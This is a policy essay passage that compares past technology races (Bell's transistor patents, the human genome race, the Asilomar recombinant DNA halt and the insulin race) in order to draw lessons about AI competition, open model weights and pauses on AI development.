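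The United States could risk giving up its biological weapons first because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An AI developer that stopped would have no such substitute, and would also lose customers. However, frontier training is harder to hide than a biological weapons programme because it takes huge numbers of chips from a few manufacturers and enough electricity for a city. A secret copy of a finished model would be hard to find, since it fits on a few storage drives. An agreement that limited training would therefore be much easier to check than one that required countries to delete models they already had.

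### The races nobody remembers

Lessons drawn from famous weapons races leave out the cases in which two countries could have competed over a new weapon but didn't. Those cases probably led to no crisis, spending scandal or book. Suppose countries shared 100 dangerous technologies and five of them led to arms races. A historian who studied only those five would find that sharing came before a race every time, even though only 5% of the shared technologies led to one.

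Miller's research shows how much overlooked cases can matter. Five countries had nuclear energy programmes before they sought a bomb: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. They are among the best-known examples in the debate over civilian nuclear help. But Miller also lists 28 countries, including Belgium, Mexico, Finland and Japan, that had energy programmes and never made a serious attempt to build a bomb.

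## What past civilian technology races show

Rivals in civilian technology compete for customers, patents and scientific credit, so the way they make money is closer to that of AI developers than the way navies or weapons laboratories do. In three of these races, access to important knowledge changed suddenly. In the first, a telephone company opened its patents under pressure from the government. In the second, a public project published its results every day while a private rival sold similar ones. In the third, biologists halted some experiments with a new technique, then raced to make a medicine with it.

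### How Bell opened the transistor

The Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, and its research arm, Bell Labs, was arguably the most inventive industrial laboratory in the world. In 1947 its physicists invented the transistor, a small, reliable switch and amplifier that could replace vacuum tubes. Two years later, the government sued to break up the company, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market, partly by refusing to license patents.

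In 1952, Bell began licensing its transistor patents to any company that paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, and it taught other companies how to use them (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021, *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*). More than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day course that April, and the published course notes became known as "Ma Bell's cookbook". Bell's managers wanted to look less like monopolists during the lawsuit, while its engineers hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. Sony, then small and struggling, bought a licence in 1953 and later sold more than 1.5 million units of one pocket radio model.

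Inventors who build on a patent are supposed to cite it, so Nagler and colleagues counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared 72 transistor patents with others from the same year and field that had the same number of earlier citations. After licensing began, the transistor patents gained extra citations equal to about 135% of the comparison group's average.

Citations did not rise further after 1956, when the patents became free. Getting access to the technology and learning to use it apparently mattered more than the price. If AI is similar, a charge for large commercial users, like the one in Kimi K3's licence, may do little to slow a model's spread. But hardly any patents are comparable to the transistor's, and other companies might have made some of the same inventions a few years later.

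### What free patents did to Bell's own research

The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a settlement, known as a consent decree, that did not break up the company. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone, and could no longer enter industries outside telecommunications. This is the closest historical test of the argument that free access reduces a leader's margins and so weakens its effort.

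Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, estimated how the decree changed the number of new patents that cited Bell's. The effect began in 1955 because Bell had proposed free or cheap licences in 1954 and other companies expected a settlement.

| Who cited Bell's patents | Change from 1955 to 1960 |
|---|---|
| All other companies and inventors | 17% more |
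| Young, small companies and individual inventors | 32% more |
| Older or larger companies | 6% more |
| Companies that already shared patents with Bell | No clear change |
| Bell itself | About 32% fewer |

Watzinger and colleagues' estimates imply that Bell cited every hundred of these patents about 1.3 times a year under the decree and would have cited them about 1.9 times a year without it. Other companies' citations rose by 2 a year per hundred patents, so follow-on work still grew overall.

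The fall of a third is weaker support for the argument about margins than it looks, because Bell didn't do less research in total. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960 and 15,000 in 1965, and Bell filed only slightly fewer patents than if it had kept pace with other companies. In 1959, two of its researchers invented the type of transistor that later became the most widely manufactured device in history. The decree had also banned Bell from doing business outside telecommunications, where more than half of the opened patents were mainly useful. Bell therefore had little reason to keep developing those ideas, whether or not other companies could use them free.

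The decree also cost Bell little money. Regulators let the company charge telephone customers enough to cover its costs and earn a set return, so customers in effect paid for its research. Bell could still charge about the same rates as before for patents issued after the decree. Shares in AT&T, Bell's parent company, outperformed those of other large companies by about 11% in early 1954, around when the settlement talks began, though investors were probably relieved that the government might not break it up. OpenAI and Anthropic have no guaranteed return, so Bell's experience can't show what they would do if free models took away much of their profit.

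Better evidence comes from companies without such protection. Watzinger and colleagues cite a study by Galasso and Schankerman of what companies do after a court cancels one of their patents. Large companies generally continued to develop the idea, but when the patent was outside their main business, they moved their research to a related field. A closed AI developer might likewise respond to free models by giving up on routine summaries and spending more on the hard problems that free models can't yet solve. The frontier could then advance as fast as before, at least while customers will pay for solutions to those problems.

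Free access to Bell's patents did not lead to a surge of inventions in telephone equipment, the market the government had wanted to open. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Bell's own factory and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. A competitor could use Bell's technology but had hardly anyone to sell to. AI developers don't control their customers as completely, but a newcomer with open weights can face a similar obstacle if established companies have already reserved most of the chips it would need.

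Bell also responded by holding back newer work. Only patents issued before 24 January 1956 would be free, so from early 1955 Bell delayed its pending applications. A law that made AI developers open their existing models could likewise lead them to postpone releases or keep their next models private. The case provides little evidence about how carefully developers would treat safety, because nobody feared that a badly made transistor would endanger the public.

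### A public project with a private rival

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, set out in 1990 to read the complete sequence of human DNA by 2005. In 1996, the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences online within 24 hours. The previous American rule had allowed six months. A second meeting in 1997 reaffirmed the policy, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*. The scientists wanted other researchers to use the data quickly, and some also hoped to discourage companies from patenting genes.

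In May 1998, the scientist Craig Venter announced a new company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the whole human genome within three years. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* reports that scientists on the publicly funded project at first insisted his plan was no challenge to them. They later brought their deadline forward to 2003 and promised a working draft by the end of 2001, roughly when Celera expected to finish. In March 1999 they moved the timetable up again. The two sides announced their drafts together on 26 June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

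Many observers credited Celera with the Human Genome Project's new timetable. Data release alone can't explain the change, since the project had been posting its results for two years before Celera appeared. The project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule, but sequencing methods were improving and it might have finished early without a rival.

Openness still affected the race, because Celera could download everything the public project found. According to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, critics argued that the company could not have finished in three years without this data. The public project was helping a competitor that gave much less back, but it had no profits to protect, and every gene it posted was one that Celera could no longer sell exclusively. It responded to competition by publishing faster. A developer that gives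 away AI models to weaken a rival's business has the same reason to hurry, so free releases can make winning less valuable and also speed up the race.

Haste also affected the quality of the work. The public project had been aiming for a near-perfect sequence but instead published a draft with gaps first. It then spent two more years filling them, while Celera stopped at its draft. The delay in checking did little harm because scientists could correct errors in the sequence later, whereas an AI developer can't recall weights it released too early.

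### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera's data also allows a separate estimate of the value of openness. The company let academics use its sequence free for non-commercial research, but drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions covered a gene only until the public project had sequenced it too. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) found that they had applied to 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes at some point.

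By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests for 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of the difference arose because the public scientists had targeted medically important genes early, leaving Celera with less promising ones. After allowing for this, Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

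Williams also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, in an order that seemed unrelated to how promising they were. Scientists eventually published about as much each year on the later group as on the earlier one, but they still knew less about the later genes' links to diseases and other traits. The results are consistent with each extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year's research.

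Even so, the total loss was small. If research was delayed by one year on 1,047 genes and by two years on 635, the delays add up to 2,317 years. Spread over all 27,882 genes, that is like delaying the whole genome by one month. This treats every gene as equally important, but it suggests that Celera's entry was worthwhile if it brought the sequence forward by more than a few weeks. Williams does not estimate that benefit. The 20% to 30% figure is relative to a case in which Celera gave its data away, and without Celera those genes might not have been available any sooner.

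Celera's restrictions would have done much more harm if the public project had not been about to release the data for free. Celera could still charge for a head start. Venter said the drug companies knew the data would soon be public but "didn't want to wait for it". This supports the view that a closed AI developer can earn good money from a short lead. But a company that can sell its data for only two years has little reason to spend money on perfecting it, which may be partly why Celera left the last gaps to the public project.

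Other restrictions may do less harm. A later study by Sampat and Williams, cited by Nagler and colleagues, found that gene patents had no effect on follow-on research.

### A halt that scientists respected

By 1973, biologists had learned to cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into bacteria, which would then copy it. Some feared creating a dangerous microbe, so in July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments. The committee invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, to the Asilomar conference in February 1975. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the conference's draft safety rules for the time being as soon as the meeting ended. Full guidelines followed in June 1976, although Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*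 that the risks were still hypothetical years later.

Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, knows of no scientist who broke the voluntary halt. The halt was easier to keep than a pause in AI would be, because few laboratories had mastered the technique, commercial products were years away, and interim rules replaced the halt after seven months.

Meanwhile, researchers at Harvard and Cambridge learned to read DNA about ten times as fast, and others became better at building genes from chemicals. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, reports that research resumed at an extraordinary pace when the full guidelines came out. This resembles the overhang that some people expect after an AI pause, though Heninger's study of interrupted technologies rarely found one. But gene splicing was only a year old when the halt began, so we have no earlier trend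 to show whether progress was faster than it would otherwise have been.

Competition soon tested the rules. In early 1977, Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was trying to insert the rat insulin gene into bacteria. He used a carrier, a small ring of DNA, that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. He apparently misunderstood the difference at first, but by 2 March, when he confirmed that the experiment had worked, he had known for almost four weeks that the carrier was not certified. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a permitted carrier. In May, the heads of the laboratories announced the result without mentioning the first attempt, which a reporter for the journal Science revealed in September.

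The breach endangered nobody, since the forbidden carrier was safer than the permitted one. Cook-Deegan thinks competition contributed to it, because laboratories were in such a hurry that they used the telephone to pass on news about certification. But rivalry didn't make everyone careless. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who called the dangers imaginary, complained publicly about the rules but still followed them.

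### The gene that needed no special laboratory

When diabetics were still using insulin from animals, research groups competed to develop a bacterium that made human insulin, which would be valuable. Genentech's *Cloning Insulin* recounts that Eli Lilly, the main American insulin producer, signed contracts with competing groups. Lilly would have a product to sell whichever group won, much as a chipmaker gains from AI no matter which developer leads.

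Groups at Harvard, led by Walter Gilbert, and at UCSF planned to copy the natural gene from human cells. The NIH guidelines required the strictest level of containment, P4, for such work, which in practice meant using a military biological weapons laboratory. Gilbert arranged a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. Ullrich went to a Lilly site in France, where the rules were slightly looser, but his materials became contaminated on the way. Even for the less dangerous work with rat genes, Gilbert's group had spent a year in a laboratory at MIT because Harvard had not finished its own, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978).

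Genentech, which the UCSF biologist Herbert Boyer had founded with an investor in 1976, instead paid chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build the insulin gene from ready-made chemicals. The guidelines did not cover synthetic genes, so Genentech could put the gene into bacteria in a rented warehouse near San Francisco. It announced success on 6 September 1978, according to *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’*.

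Boyer had chosen this method partly to avoid the rules, after seeing them disrupt other people's experiments, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The rules were only part of the reason Genentech won. Stern points out that university scientists also had students to train and wanted to learn how genes work, and they could learn more about that from a natural gene than a synthetic one. Genentech only needed bacteria that made insulin. Still, its competitors had to go overseas to do experiments that Genentech could do at home.

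The guidelines bound only some of the contenders, and the others won as a result, but the exemption had a sensible basis. Regulators were worried about unknown pieces of animal and virus DNA getting into living bacteria, and chemists who build a gene know exactly what is in it. The rules favored what was probably the safer method, and that method still produced the medicine.

Rules for AI would also push developers towards methods the rules did not cover. If governments limited only the size of training runs, developers would put more effort into distillation, or into letting a finished model work longer on each problem. This shift would help only if those methods were less dangerous, which someone would have to check. A limit that applied only to careful developers, or only in one country, would not have even this possible benefit, because it would move the same work to people who took less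 care.

### What it cost to enter, and what the winner gained

Genentech started with $1,000 from its founders and then raised $100,000. It could challenge Harvard because much of what it needed was already public or easy to share. It used the same DNA carrier that had got Ullrich into trouble, and Gilbert himself had suggested an important step in an earlier experiment by its partners. Publication also made established groups work harder. A few months after UCSF published its rat insulin result, Gilbert dropped his group's approach and recruited a more experienced researcher, who within six months got bacteria to make rat insulin.

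Open AI models don't give newcomers nearly as good a chance of reaching the front as transistor licences did. A transistor licence cost about $245,000 in today's money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in one quarter of 2026, enough for about 40,000 such licences. The 32% rise in follow-on work by small companies after 1956 is therefore better evidence about how AI spreads than about how many companies can compete at the front.

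Bell's case also concerned patents, which let other companies use an idea but left them to develop it. Open weights are a finished product, so they may spread faster than Bell's technology did, but other developers may learn less from them. Bell's transistor course, like the scientific training under Atoms for Peace, taught people skills they could apply to their own inventions.

The value of being first differs too. American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of issue, so an inventor who was a few weeks ahead could in principle keep competitors out for that long. Genentech patented its human insulin and earned royalties from Lilly, though Harvard, which lost the race, also obtained a broad patent on getting bacteria to release the proteins they make. AI developers can rarely keep rivals away for long, because free models tend to catch up within months. If that continues, being first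 in AI is worth less than it was in the insulin race. It would be worth far more if AI becomes able to improve itself and the leader gains a permanent lead, which was not at stake in any of these cases.

Governments also had leverage over biologists that they lack over AI developers. NIH could enforce its guidelines because most laboratories depended on its grants. It suspended some of Thomas's funding for five months during an investigation into missing paperwork, which eventually cleared him. In 1980, Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, inserted recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without proper approval. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. Frontier AI developers are privately funded, as Genentech was, so a rule attached to research grants would hardly affect them.
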